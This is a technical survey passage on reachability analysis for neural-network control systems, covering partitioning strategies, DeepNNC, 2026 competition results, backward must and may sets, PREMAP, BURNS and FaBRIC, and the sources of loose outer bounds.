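Cutting every variable into equal parts wastes computation on pieces whose bounds are already good enough. The algorithm in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* avoids this when bounding a network's outputs. It simulates the network on sampled inputs and records the range of the outputs. If the outer interval for a piece lies within this range, splitting the piece cannot tighten the overall bounds, so the algorithm does not split it. It bisects the other pieces until their width falls below a chosen tolerance.

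*Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (2020) changes the order in which pieces are split. Its greedy version always splits the piece whose outer set extends furthest beyond the sampled range, so it gives tighter bounds for the same amount of computation. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) extends these techniques to closed loops. Splitting and a faster way of computing the bounds made its outer sets five times tighter than Reach-SDP's in 1/150 of the time.

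*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) estimates how fast the computed intervals contract and uses the estimate to decide when and where to split. It also separates splitting the states from bounding the network, so finer pieces add little computation.

Splitting an outer set later in a run can tighten the proof, but it cannot refute a property on its own, because a piece may contain no state that the system reaches.

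### The cost of more variables

Splitting each of n uncertain starting variables into k parts gives kⁿ pieces. With ten parts each, two variables give 100 pieces and six give a million. Everett, Habibi and How therefore recommend splitting mainly for large starting sets with few dimensions.

The quadrotor benchmark has 12 state variables, of which six start at exactly zero and need no splitting. CROWN-Reach cut three of the other six into eight parts each and a fourth into two, which gave 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. Cutting all six into eight parts each would give 262,144 pieces and take about ten days at the same average time per piece.

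JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the full starting set, in which the six variables each range from −0.4 to 0.4. It succeeded in 10 seconds for a set one hundredth as wide in each variable. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, of them.

The number of pieces also depends on how tight the bounds are for each piece. In the table below, the NNV results come from the 2025 competition (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025), and the rest are from 2026.

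| Benchmark | Tool | Pieces | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 12 | 4.1 s |
| Single pendulum | NNV | 1,400 | 99 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 12 | 2.9 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 240 | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 72 | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 25 | 22 s |
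| Navigation, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 640 | 135 s |

On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used three times as many pieces as JuliaReach but took less than a tenth of the time. It analyses pieces in parallel and can bound the network on a graphics processor.

The navigation rows compare two controllers for the same task, a standard one trained on single states and a robust one trained on sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds but needed recursive splitting and 412 seconds for the standard one. Training on sets of states can thus reduce the splitting that a proof requires.

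### DeepNNC

DeepNNC, a tool by Zhang, Ruan and Xu, bounds the closed loop's reachable states by searching over starting states. It uses DeepGO's method, but each evaluation runs the whole loop instead of one pass through the network. The plant and the network can be black boxes, as long as the loop is Lipschitz continuous.

To prove this continuity, Zhang, Ruan and Xu compare two runs over one control interval of length T. Suppose the plant's rate of change has Lipschitz constant Lₓ in the state and Lᵤ in the control, and the network has constant Lₙ. If the runs are a distance d apart when the controller reads the state, their controls differ by at most Lₙd. Over the interval, this difference can push the states apart by at most LᵤLₙTd, and the plant's own motion can then amplify the distance. Grönwall's inequality, a standard bound on such growth, gives a final distance of at most

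(1 + LᵤLₙT)·e^(LₓT)·d.

Repeating the argument for each control interval and multiplying the factors gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole run. This constant can be very large. With Lₓ = Lᵤ = 1, Lₙ = 2 and T = 0.1, the factor is 1.33 per interval, or about 20,000 over 35 intervals. A search based on this constant would be very slow, so DeepNNC estimates smaller constants from the runs it has already computed.

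As in DeepGO, the search for a minimum starts with runs from the two ends, p and q, of a starting interval. If the final values there are F(p) and F(q) and the Lipschitz constant is K, no value between them can be lower than

R = (F(p) + F(q))/2 − K(q − p)/2.

The next run starts at the point where this lower bound is reached and splits the interval there. In one step of the tanh loop, runs from the endpoints 0.8 and 1.2 reach 0.468 and 0.783. With K = 1, which is safe because the slope is at most 0.847, R is 0.426. The next run starts at 0.842 and reaches 0.499, and the smaller R of the two new intervals is 0.462. After three runs, the minimum is known to lie between 0.462 and 0.468.

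With DeepGO's stopping rule and a tolerance of ε, the lowest R at the end of the search satisfies

R ≤ minimum ≤ R + ε.

A second search bounds the maximum in the same way. With one starting variable, the inner and outer intervals then differ in width by at most 2ε. With n starting variables, each nested search can add an error of ε, so the error at each end can reach nε.

As with DeepGO, the estimated constants may be too small, which would invalidate the guarantee. Zhang, Ruan and Xu prove that stopping early still gives a valid outer bound, but they assume the constants are valid. The proof also treats the computed end states as exact, so a fully rigorous version would need validated simulations.

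On six benchmarks, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds per controller. Zhang, Ruan and Xu report that it was on average 37 times faster than Sherlock, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 768 times faster than ReachNN*. In six comparisons, its sets were 4% to 77% smaller in area than those of Verisig 2.0.

They also compared the sets with the convex hull of about 1,000 simulated end states and described DeepNNC's as slightly larger. DeepNNC's set had 1.8 to 2.7 times the area of the hull in five of the six cases, and 26 times the area in the sixth, B1 with a sigmoid controller. B1's end states lie almost on a curve, so tight bounds on each variable can still enclose a large empty area.

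### The 2026 competition

Four tools took part in the neural control category in 2026. The 12 benchmarks include 23 instances because some have several controllers or starting conditions. A dash in the table means the tool reported no result.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax (continuous control) | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | – | verified, 7.1 s |
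| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.12 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU | verified, 9.0 s | verified, 2.9 s | – | verified, 65.6 s |
| TORA, tanh | verified, 2.4 s | verified, 5.9 s | verified, 0.04 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| TORA, sigmoid | verified, 4.7 s | verified, 7.1 s | verified, 0.04 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | refuted, 0.03 s | verified, 4.1 s |
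| Double pendulum, less robust | unresolved, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s | – | verified, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, more robust | refuted, 5.6 s | refuted, 1.2 s | – | refuted, 0.4 s |
| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | – | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 s | verified, 3.2 s | conflicting reports, 0.9 s | verified, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | – | unresolved, 9.5 s |
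| Spacecraft docking | unresolved, 95 s | – | – | unresolved, 7.5 s |
| Navigation, standard | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | – | unresolved |
| Navigation, robust | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 33 s | verified, 7.6 s |
| CartPole | smaller set only, 227 s | unresolved, 6.5 s | – | – |

The other eight instances belong to VerticalCAS, and the tools resolved each of them in less than 0.4 seconds. The benchmark allows the pilot several accelerations for most advisories. The tools simplified this by always using either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified three of the eight instances and refuted five. JuliaReach analysed only the four with the middle acceleration and got the same results. The refutations also hold for the original benchmark, because a pilot could choose those accelerations, but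 the proofs cover only the simplified choices.

For the full starting set, the tools between them verified 14 of the 23 instances and refuted seven. Every refutation took less than seven seconds, while the slowest proof took almost an hour. A refutation needs only one bad trajectory, whereas a proof has to cover every starting state.

The two remaining instances are CartPole and spacecraft docking. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole, and after eight seconds the cart's position and the pole's angle must be within 0.001 of their targets. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so looseness can build up over 500 control steps. CORA verified the system for a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each of four variables, which is less than 3% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach lists an unresolved "Balancing" benchmark, which is presumably CartPole.

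In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with distance from its target. JuliaReach verified this property after halving the range of each starting velocity. Splitting the full starting set into pieces of that size may not be enough, because the pieces with the highest speeds are the hardest to verify. At the closest starting position and the highest starting speed, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403.

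immrax's results are not directly comparable, because its continuous control changes the loop and, for the single pendulum, the outcome. For attitude control, the results table and the discussion list a refutation, but immrax's own section describes the benchmark as verified.

### Changes since 2025

The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware, and the four returning tools reached the same outcomes on every instance. NNV, which took part in 2025 but not in 2026, verified nine instances and refuted six, and at least one other tool also resolved each of these. NNV took 405 seconds to verify the robust navigation controller, while CORA took 2 seconds.

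The largest change in 2026 was in JuliaReach's speed, after its developers reworked its Taylor-model libraries. Its run time fell from 40 to 14 minutes on the less robust double-pendulum controller, from 232 to 66 seconds on TORA with the ReLU controller, and from 16 to 7 seconds on the unicycle. Some other runs slowed, such as attitude control, which went from 5.7 to 7.2 seconds. JuliaReach still did not resolve the quadrotor or docking benchmarks because its bounds were too loose.

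## Backward bounds: states that must reach a goal and states that may reach danger

Splitting and checked simulations follow the system forwards from its starting states. A backward analysis begins at a goal or an unsafe set, computes the earlier states that lead there, and compares them with the starting set.

Backward analysis can succeed where forward analysis fails. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. A forward analysis that uses one convex set at each time must include both routes and everything between them, so the set overlaps the obstacle and produces a spurious violation. The backward sets cover the states that lead into the obstacle. In this example they do not overlap the starting set, which proves that the robot is safe.

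### Must sets and may sets

A disturbance can give one state several possible successors, so "the states that lead to a target" has two meanings. From a state in the must set, every trajectory is in the target after t steps. From a state in the may set, at least one is. Akinwande and colleagues write next(x, t) for the set of states that the loop can reach from x in t steps. For a target X, their definitions are

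must set = {x : next(x, t) ⊆ X} and may set = {x : next(x, t) ∩ X ≠ ∅}.

In the loop x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + w, the disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is [0.3, 0.6]. For positive x, the next state is 0.5x + w. From x = 0.9 it lies between 0.35 and 0.55, always inside the target. From x = 0.5 it lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so whether it reaches the target depends on w. The one-step must set is [0.8, 1.0] and the may set is [0.4, 1.4]. Without the disturbance, both would be [0.6, 1.2].

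If the target is a goal, the reach property holds when the whole starting set lies inside the must set. A tool that cannot compute the must set exactly needs an inner approximation, because an outer one might include x = 0.7, from which w = −0.1 leads to 0.25, outside the goal.

If the target is unsafe, the avoid property holds when the starting set does not overlap the may set. Checking this requires an outer approximation of the may set, because an inner approximation might leave out x = 1.3, from which w = −0.1 leads to 0.55, inside the unsafe set.

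The opposite approximations can disprove properties. A starting state outside an outer approximation of the must set can miss the goal at that step, and a starting state inside an inner approximation of the may set can reach the unsafe set. Akinwande and colleagues compute only the approximations needed for proofs.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), which came two months before their full paper, defined backward sets as must sets for both properties. The must set is too narrow for the avoid property. In the example, x = 0.5 is outside the must set, but the disturbance w = 0.1 takes it to 0.35, which is unsafe. The earlier paper's optimisation problem allowed any admissible disturbance, so it bounded the may set anyway. The full paper separates the two definitions.

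### Why networks are hard to run backwards

Rober and colleagues name two obstacles to inverting a neural network. First, a ReLU outputs 0 for every input of 0 or less, so infinitely many inputs can produce the same output. Second, the weight matrices often have no inverse. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs gives 3 for 1 and 2, and also for 0 and 3.

One way around this is to run only the plant backwards. Everett and colleagues distinguish between states where some admissible control leads to the target and states where the network outputs such a control. The first set contains the second and depends on the plant and its control limits, but not on the network. Rober and colleagues therefore compute the first set, bound the network's output over it with a forward method such as CROWN, and keep the states where some control within those bounds leads to the target.

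In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) made multi-step backward outer sets for linear plants up to 88% less conservative with little extra computation. They also proved that a ground robot would avoid a collision in a case where forward analysis failed.

Bounds on the loop can give both inner and outer backward sets. Suppose an analysis has established only that the next state lies within 0.1 of 0.5x. This uncertainty enters the calculation exactly as the disturbance did. For every x in [0.8, 1.0], all next states within the bounds are in the target, so the real one is too, and this interval is an inner approximation. For every x outside [0.4, 1.4], no next state within the bounds is in the target, so the real one is not either, and [0.4, 1.4] is an outer approximation. If the loop follows 0.5x exactly, the true backward set is [0.6, 1.2],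 which lies between the two.

Hybrid zonotopes avoid this looseness for a ReLU controller with a linear plant because they represent the backward set exactly. For nonlinear plants, however, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024) obtain only outer sets in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*.

### Bounding a network's preimage from both sides

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce them. For a controller, it might be all the states in which the network commands a left turn. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes inner and outer approximations of the preimage from the linear bounds that CROWN uses.

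One example is the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The task is to find the inputs for which y is at least 1. They form a non-convex region with an area of 1.25, and the whole input square has an area of 4.

For the inner set, PREMAP needs a linear lower bound on y. With a slope of 1 for both neurons, the bound is y ≥ 2·x1. This guarantees y ≥ 1 wherever x1 ≥ 0.5, so all inputs in that region belong to the preimage. The region has an area of 1, which is 80% of the exact preimage's area. With a slope of 0, the bound is y ≥ 0, which doesn't guarantee y ≥ 1 anywhere, so the inner set is empty. A slope of 0 was the better choice for bounding the output range, but PREMAP chooses slopes that maximize the volume of the inner set or minimize the volume of the outer set.

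Computing the outer set requires a linear upper bound on y, here y ≤ x1 + 2. An input can give y ≥ 1 only if x1 + 2 ≥ 1. Every input in the square satisfies this, so the outer set is the whole square, which has 3.2 times the area of the preimage.

If PREMAP splits the square at x1 = 0, both neurons' totals lie between −2 and 1 in the left half. The upper bound there improves to (2·x1 + 4)/3, which excludes all inputs with x1 below −0.5. The outer set shrinks to an area of 3, or 2.4 times the preimage's area.

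PREMAP repeatedly splits the piece in which the approximation and the preimage differ most in volume. It can split a piece either at a value of one input or where one neuron's pre-activation is zero. If several linear conditions define the output set, each gives a linear bound on the inputs, and together these bounds define a polytope. The union of the polytopes from all pieces approximates the preimage. PREMAP estimates volumes by sampling, but it uses these estimates only to guide the search. The linear bounds guarantee that the resulting sets are valid.

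In one test, a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots, one in each quarter of a square. The table gives the results for the positions the network assigns to the first lot. The exact method is by Matoba and Fleuret. Kotha and colleagues developed Invprop to compute outer approximations, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to compute inner ones too.

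| Method | Time | Volume divided by exact volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact method | 3,111 s | 1 |
| PREMAP, inner | 1.12 s | 0.957 |
| PREMAP, outer | 1.12 s | 1.092 |
| Invprop, inner | 2.64 s | 0.921 |
| Invprop, outer | 0.91 s | 1.043 |

The ratios are estimates from random samples. PREMAP's gap is about 13.5% of the preimage's volume. PREMAP could achieve a smaller gap, but Zhang and colleagues set it to stop once the ratios passed 0.90 and 1.10. It used four polytopes for each approximation, while the exact preimage has ten.

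PREMAP was also much faster than the exact method on the nine VerticalCAS networks. The exact method took 6,363 seconds on average. PREMAP took 10.8 seconds to compute an inner set with 91% of the preimage's volume, and 1.0 second to compute an outer set with 104%.

The exact method cannot handle the larger controllers in the tests. For one of these, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, PREMAP needed 677 polytopes and 590 seconds to build an inner set covering 75% of the preimage in the largest input region tested. An outer set with 124% of the preimage's volume took 43 polytopes and 42 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain that the edges of each piece help bound the outer set, whereas an inner set must satisfy stricter conditions than those edges.

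All these results concern one pass through a network. A backward set for the closed loop must also account for the plant, usually over several steps.

### BURNS and the nearest failure

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) computes inner backward sets for ReLU controllers with nonlinear plants in discrete time. Sidrane and Tumova released the method in 2025 and presented it as the first of its kind. They adapted its central idea from robustness tests for image classifiers, which look for the smallest change to an image that could alter its label. BURNS similarly looks for the smallest change to a starting state that could make the system miss its goal.

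To find states that reach the goal in k steps, it proceeds as follows:

1. It encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds.
2. It writes k steps of the loop as a mixed-integer linear program. The program represents the ReLU network exactly, as Sherlock's does.
3. It samples states and simulates them until it finds one, x_d, that is in the goal after k steps.
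4. It asks the solver for the state nearest to x_d from which the enclosed loop can be outside the goal, or on its edge, after k steps.
5. If that state is a distance ε away, every state closer to x_d reaches the goal. With distance measured as the largest difference in any one variable, these states fill a box around x_d.

BURNS repeats steps 3 to 5 for more samples, and the union of the boxes is the inner set.

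In the small loop, the enclosure allows any next state within 0.1 of 0.5x, and the goal is [0.3, 0.6]. The nearest possible failure to the sample x_d = 0.85 is at 0.8, where the next state can be as low as 0.3, so the box is [0.8, 0.9]. A second sample at 0.97 gives the box [0.94, 1.0], leaving the states between 0.9 and 0.94 uncovered. A single sample at 0.9 would have covered all of [0.8, 1.0].

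The solver may find a spurious failure, because the enclosure allows behaviour that the plant does not have. This makes the box smaller than necessary but does not make it wrong. Sidrane and Tumova prove that the boxes are valid if the solver finds the true minimum. If the solver stopped early at a more distant failure, the box could be too large.

BURNS was tested on a robot that moves in a plane at constant speed, while a network with three layers of 10 neurons sets its heading. The backward sets covered seven steps. The test used 10,000 random samples per step to estimate the share of the true backward set that the boxes cover.

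| Boxes per step | Total time | Coverage at each step | Coverage of all steps combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.1 min | 15–67% | 59% |
| 15 | 8.5 min | 64–89% | 88% |
| 25 | 13.2 min | 80–96% | 94% |

The seventh step alone took more than half of the time, because the program for k steps contains k copies of the loop.

Sidrane and Tumova then checked whether two starting sets lie inside the union of all the boxes. With 15 or 25 boxes per step, the first set does, which proves that the robot reaches the goal from every state in it. With five boxes per step, the proof fails, although the controller is the same. The second set does not lie inside the union with any of the three numbers of boxes. The robot may still reach the goal from that set, since even the best inner set left out about 6% of the true one.

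The union over all steps also suits deadline properties like TORA's, because it combines starting states that reach the goal at different steps. The backward reach condition of Akinwande and colleagues is stricter, because it requires the must set for a single number of steps to contain the whole starting set.

### Outer sets in FaBRIC

In March 2026, Akinwande and colleagues combined backward and forward analysis in a method called FaBRIC, which handles discrete-time nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers. Like BURNS, it encloses the plant between piecewise-linear bounds and encodes the loop as a mixed-integer linear program.

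Its algorithm for outer sets, DRiPy, minimises and maximises each state variable over all states from which some admissible disturbance leads to the target. The results are the sides of a box that contains the may set. The optimisation requires an enclosure of the plant over some region. At first this region is the system's whole operating domain, which is so large that the bounds are loose. Rober and colleagues reduce the region with known limits on the control, but tight limits are often hard to obtain. DRiPy instead uses each box it computes as the region for the next round, a refinement that Everett and two co-authors had introduced for linear plants in 2023.

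The plant x⁺ = x² illustrates the effect. Let the target be [1, 1.21] and the operating domain [0, 2], so that the exact backward set is [1, 1.1]. On [0, 2], x² lies below the line 2x, which joins the ends of the curve, and above the line 2x − 1, which is tangent to the curve at the midpoint. The next state can be 1 or more only if 2x ≥ 1, and 1.21 or less only if 2x − 1 ≤ 1.21, which gives the box [0.5, 1.105]. Redrawing the two lines over this box gives [0.967, 1.105], and a third round gives [0.998, 1.102]. The width has fallen from 2 to 0.104, close to the exact 0.1.

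In the experiments, DRiPy stopped when a round improved the volume by less than 1%, or after ten rounds. The calculations covered five steps at once, which avoids the looseness that repeating a one-step calculation five times can add at every step.

### Inner sets in FaBRIC

The three algorithms for inner sets start from an outer box and look for a smaller box whose states must all reach the goal. They accept a candidate only if it passes a forward check, which computes an outer approximation of the states that the loop can reach from the candidate and tests whether this approximation lies inside the goal. An accepted box is therefore a valid inner set, however the algorithm found it.

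SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each variable. In the small loop with the disturbance, the outer box is [0.4, 1.4], with centre 0.9 and radius 0.5. Scaling the radius by a factor ρ gives next states between 0.35 − 0.25ρ and 0.55 + 0.25ρ. These stay in [0.3, 0.6] if ρ is at most 0.2, so the result is [0.8, 1.0], the exact must set. When the must set is not centred in the outer box, SHARP may miss most of it. It also needs many forward checks, each of which can be slow.

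To reduce the number of checks, CRISP spreads sample points evenly over the outer box, tests which reach the goal, and finds a large box inside the convex hull of the successful points. Unlike SHARP's box, this one can be anywhere in the outer box.

If the must set has a hole, as a ring does, the convex hull of the successful points also covers the hole, so CRISP's candidate may fail the forward check. CLEAN is designed for such cases and searches for a large box that contains none of the unsuccessful points. This is harder because the solver has to choose, for each unsuccessful point, the variable in which the box excludes it.

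If a candidate from CRISP or CLEAN fails the forward check, the algorithm uses it as the new outer box and samples again inside it. After ten failed rounds, the algorithm returns the empty set, even though the must set may not be empty.

### Volumes and times on three benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested the algorithms on TORA and Unicycle, which each have four state variables, and on Attitude, which has six. For each benchmark, they trained new small, medium and large controllers to imitate a conventional one. The medium controller has three hidden layers of 100 neurons for TORA, one layer of 500 for Unicycle and three layers of 64 for Attitude. All the backward sets cover five steps.

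For outer sets, they compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, Rober and colleagues' method for nonlinear plants. These are the volumes and times for the medium controllers.

| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 0.139 in 1.1 s | 0.157 in 2.6 s | 0.041 in 5.2 s |
| Unicycle | 1,700 in 4,981 s | 151 in 55 s | 42 in 125 s |
| Attitude | 373,000 in 1,903 s | 25,700 in 91 s | 125 in 1,060 s |

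With refinement, DRiPy's outer sets were about 3, 40 and 3,000 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's. On Attitude, HyBReach-MILP's set fills 63% of the operating domain (volume about 593,000) and so rules out little, while DRiPy's fills 0.02%. Part of the difference comes from the 900-second limit on each solver call. HyBReach-MILP often reached this limit, and its volumes then reflect the best bounds the solver had proved by that time.

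Refinement took 1,898 seconds for the small Unicycle controller and 1,611 seconds for the large one, both longer than for the medium controller.

For inner sets, the comparison was with BURNS, which Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented from its description. The table again shows the medium controllers.

| Benchmark | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 0.000635 in 33 s | 0.0000185 in 6.7 s | 0.000382 in 8.8 s | 0.0000024 in 6.8 s |
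| Unicycle | no volume, 1,524 s | 0.0059 in 126 s | 0.0343 in 117 s | 0.0147 in 36 s |
| Attitude | failed | 0.000131 in 18,528 s | 0.000668 in 5,724 s | 0.000447 in 14,280 s |

BURNS found the largest inner sets on TORA, 1.7 times as large as CRISP's for the small and medium controllers and 1.2 times as large for the large one, but it took about four to five times as long. On Unicycle, it finished but returned no set with positive volume. On Attitude, it had trouble finding any state that reaches the goal, even with up to 50 million samples, because it samples the whole six-dimensional domain. CRISP and CLEAN sample only the outer box, which is far smaller.

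Of the three new algorithms, CRISP found the largest set in every case except the large Unicycle controller, where CLEAN's set was almost twice as large. SHARP always found a set, but it was usually small.

Even the best inner sets are small compared with the goals. The goal's volume is 0.16 for TORA and 1 for the other two benchmarks, so CRISP's sets for the medium controllers have 0.2%, 3.4% and 0.07% of the goal's volume. Perhaps few states are certain to be in the goal after exactly five steps, or perhaps the search missed most of them. An outer set computed from the same goal would help decide between these explanations.

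The outer volumes in the first table cannot serve this purpose because those sets start from the avoid sets, while the inner sets start from the goals. The inner and outer volumes for a benchmark therefore do not bracket one set, and their ratio does not measure looseness. The algorithms for inner sets first need an outer set for the goal, but Akinwande and colleagues do not report its volume.

### Where forward and backward sets meet

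FaBRIC divides a run of T steps into F forward steps from the starting set and B backward steps from the target. To prove a reach property, it checks whether the outer forward set after F steps lies inside the inner backward set of the goal. If it does, every trajectory must reach the goal in the remaining B steps.

FaBRIC proves an avoid property by checking that the forward sets up to step F miss the unsafe set, and that the set at step F also misses the backward outer sets for all remaining steps. In the small loop with the disturbance, suppose [0.3, 0.6] is unsafe and x starts between 3.2 and 3.6. After one forward step, x lies between 1.5 and 1.9. This interval misses both the unsafe set and the unsafe set's one-step may set, [0.4, 1.4], so the system is safe for two steps.

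A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one, so Akinwande and colleagues used fewer backward steps, with 15 forward and 5 backward for TORA, 47 and 3 for Unicycle, and 8 and 2 for Attitude. The next table compares the times for the medium controllers with those of forward analysis alone. One forward run can check both properties, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, total |
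| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s | 16.7 s |
| Unicycle | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s | 521 s |
| Attitude | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s | 10,808 s |

The combination helped most on Unicycle, the benchmark with the longest run. FaBRIC replaced only three of the 50 forward steps there, but it was more than four times as fast for each property, and more than seven times as fast with the large controller. For both properties together, it was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast, depending on the controller.

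On TORA, forward analysis takes only a few seconds, and adding backward analysis makes the total time more than seven times as long for the medium controller. On Attitude, FaBRIC is faster than forward analysis for the avoid property alone but slower for the reach property, which needs repeated forward checks to find an inner set. Proving both properties on Attitude would be faster with forward analysis. Akinwande and colleagues leave the choice of F and B to the user and plan to automate it.

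### Steering towards a goal

*Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that computes inner and outer backward sets from the same target, but adds a correction, within fixed limits, to the plant's input at every step. The backward set contains the states from which some sequence of corrections brings the system into the target.

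This set is defined like a may set, with the correction in place of the disturbance. It is not a must set, because the network alone may miss the target. If an engineer could choose w in the small loop as a correction, the system could reach [0.3, 0.6] in one step from any state in [0.4, 1.4]. For x = 0.5, a correction of 0.1 would be enough.

No sequence of corrections can succeed from a starting state outside the outer approximation. For any starting state inside the inner approximation, a suitable sequence exists, and an optimiser can find it one step at a time.

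To compute the inner set, Zhang and colleagues replace the nonlinear part of the plant with a linear approximation and bound the error. They then shrink the target by that bound on every side and compute the exact backward set of the simpler system. A correction that brings the simpler system into the smaller target also brings the real system into the original target. They represent the set using one constrained zonotope (a hybrid zonotope without the binary terms) for each on/off pattern of the network's neurons that can occur.

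Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model of a car that moves at constant speed, with a controller that has two hidden layers of five neurons. From one starting state, the network alone missed the target after ten steps, while the network with corrections reached it. They also plotted the inner and outer sets for the last three steps before the target, but they gave no volumes, so the size of the gap between the sets is unmeasured.

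## Where loose outer bounds come from

An outer set can be loose for several reasons. Tools replace activation functions with simpler bounds, approximate the plant's motion with some error, enclose sets of other shapes in boxes, convert sets from one representation to another, and treat the control as if it were independent of the state. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, tighter bounds on the network help little if most of the excess arises when the tool combines the network with the plant.

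### Exact network bounds and a loose loop

The small tanh loop x⁺ = x + u, with u = −0.5·tanh(x) and x between 0.8 and 1.2, isolates dependency loss. The control ranges from −0.417 at x = 1.2 to −0.332 at x = 0.8. This range is exact, so no tool can improve on it. Adding the ranges of x and u as though they were independent gives

[0.8 − 0.417, 1.2 − 0.332] = [0.383, 0.868].

The true range after one step is [0.468, 0.783], so the computed interval is 54% too wide. Its lower end combines the state 0.8 with the control for the state 1.2, which never happens.

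The controller pushes larger states down harder, which offsets part of the spread in x. The range of x is 0.4 wide and the range of u is 0.085 wide. The true width after the step is their difference, 0.315, but bounding x and u separately gives their sum, 0.485. Feedback controllers usually push against deviations like this, so dependency loss is common in control loops.

The error also compounds over successive steps. After a second step, the computed interval is [0.033, 0.685], more than three times as wide as the true range of [0.250, 0.456]. Near x = 0, where the control has a slope of about −0.5, each step multiplies the computed width by about 1.5 and the true width by about 0.5.

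Slightly looser bounds on the network give a much tighter result if they keep the control's dependence on the state. For x between 0.8 and 1.2, the control lies between two parallel lines with slope −0.212, which are 0.0064 apart. These lines give a control range of [−0.423, −0.332], slightly wider than the exact range. But adding x to each line before computing the range bounds x plus the control by [0.462, 0.783], which is 2% wider than the true range.

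Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison on B1 in *ReachNN*, using a controller with both ReLU and tanh neurons. When they described the control only by an interval, the outer sets grew until they exceeded the tool's tolerance at 25 steps. When they used a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, the outer sets stayed tight for all 35 steps and were enough to prove that the system reaches its goal.

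### Bounding the control only where it matters

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) ranks three ways of linking the control to the state. Its method tracks the lower and upper ends of each state variable's interval over time. Together, these intervals form a box. To move a variable's lower end safely, the method has to check only the face of the box where the variable equals that lower end.

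The "global" version bounds the network over the whole box. The "local" version bounds it separately on each face. The "hybrid" version computes linear bounds over the whole box with CROWN, then evaluates them on each face.

For x' = −0.5·tanh(x), again with x between 0.8 and 1.2, the lower end falls at a rate of 0.332 and the upper end at 0.417, so the true interval narrows at a rate of 0.085. In the global version, the lower end falls at 0.417 and the upper end at 0.332, so the interval widens at 0.085. The hybrid version, using the two parallel lines from above, narrows at 0.078. The local version is exact here because each face is a single point.

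Jafarpour and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the local box lies inside the hybrid box, which lies inside the global one. The global and hybrid versions run CROWN once per integration step, while the local version runs it once for each state variable. The hybrid version therefore tightens the global bounds without extra runs of CROWN.

For linear plants, they also prove that combining the coefficients of the plant and the network before bounding them gives bounds at least as tight as the hybrid version's. For example, let x1' = x2 + u, where u = −0.8·x2 and x2 lies between −1 and 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives [−1.8, 1.8]. Combining them first gives 0.2·x2, with range [−0.2, 0.2].

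### Boxes, integration and error estimates

Enclosing the reachable set in a box adds excess even without a controller. Suppose a plant rotates a square by 45 degrees around its centre at every step. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. If the tool continues from this box, the area doubles again at the next step. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the computed box is 256 times as large. This accumulation is an example of the wrapping effect. It does not occur in the tanh loop, where the exact range of the only state variable is an interval.

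Integration adds error even when the starting set is a single state, and smaller time steps do not always reduce it, as RINO's results for B1 showed.

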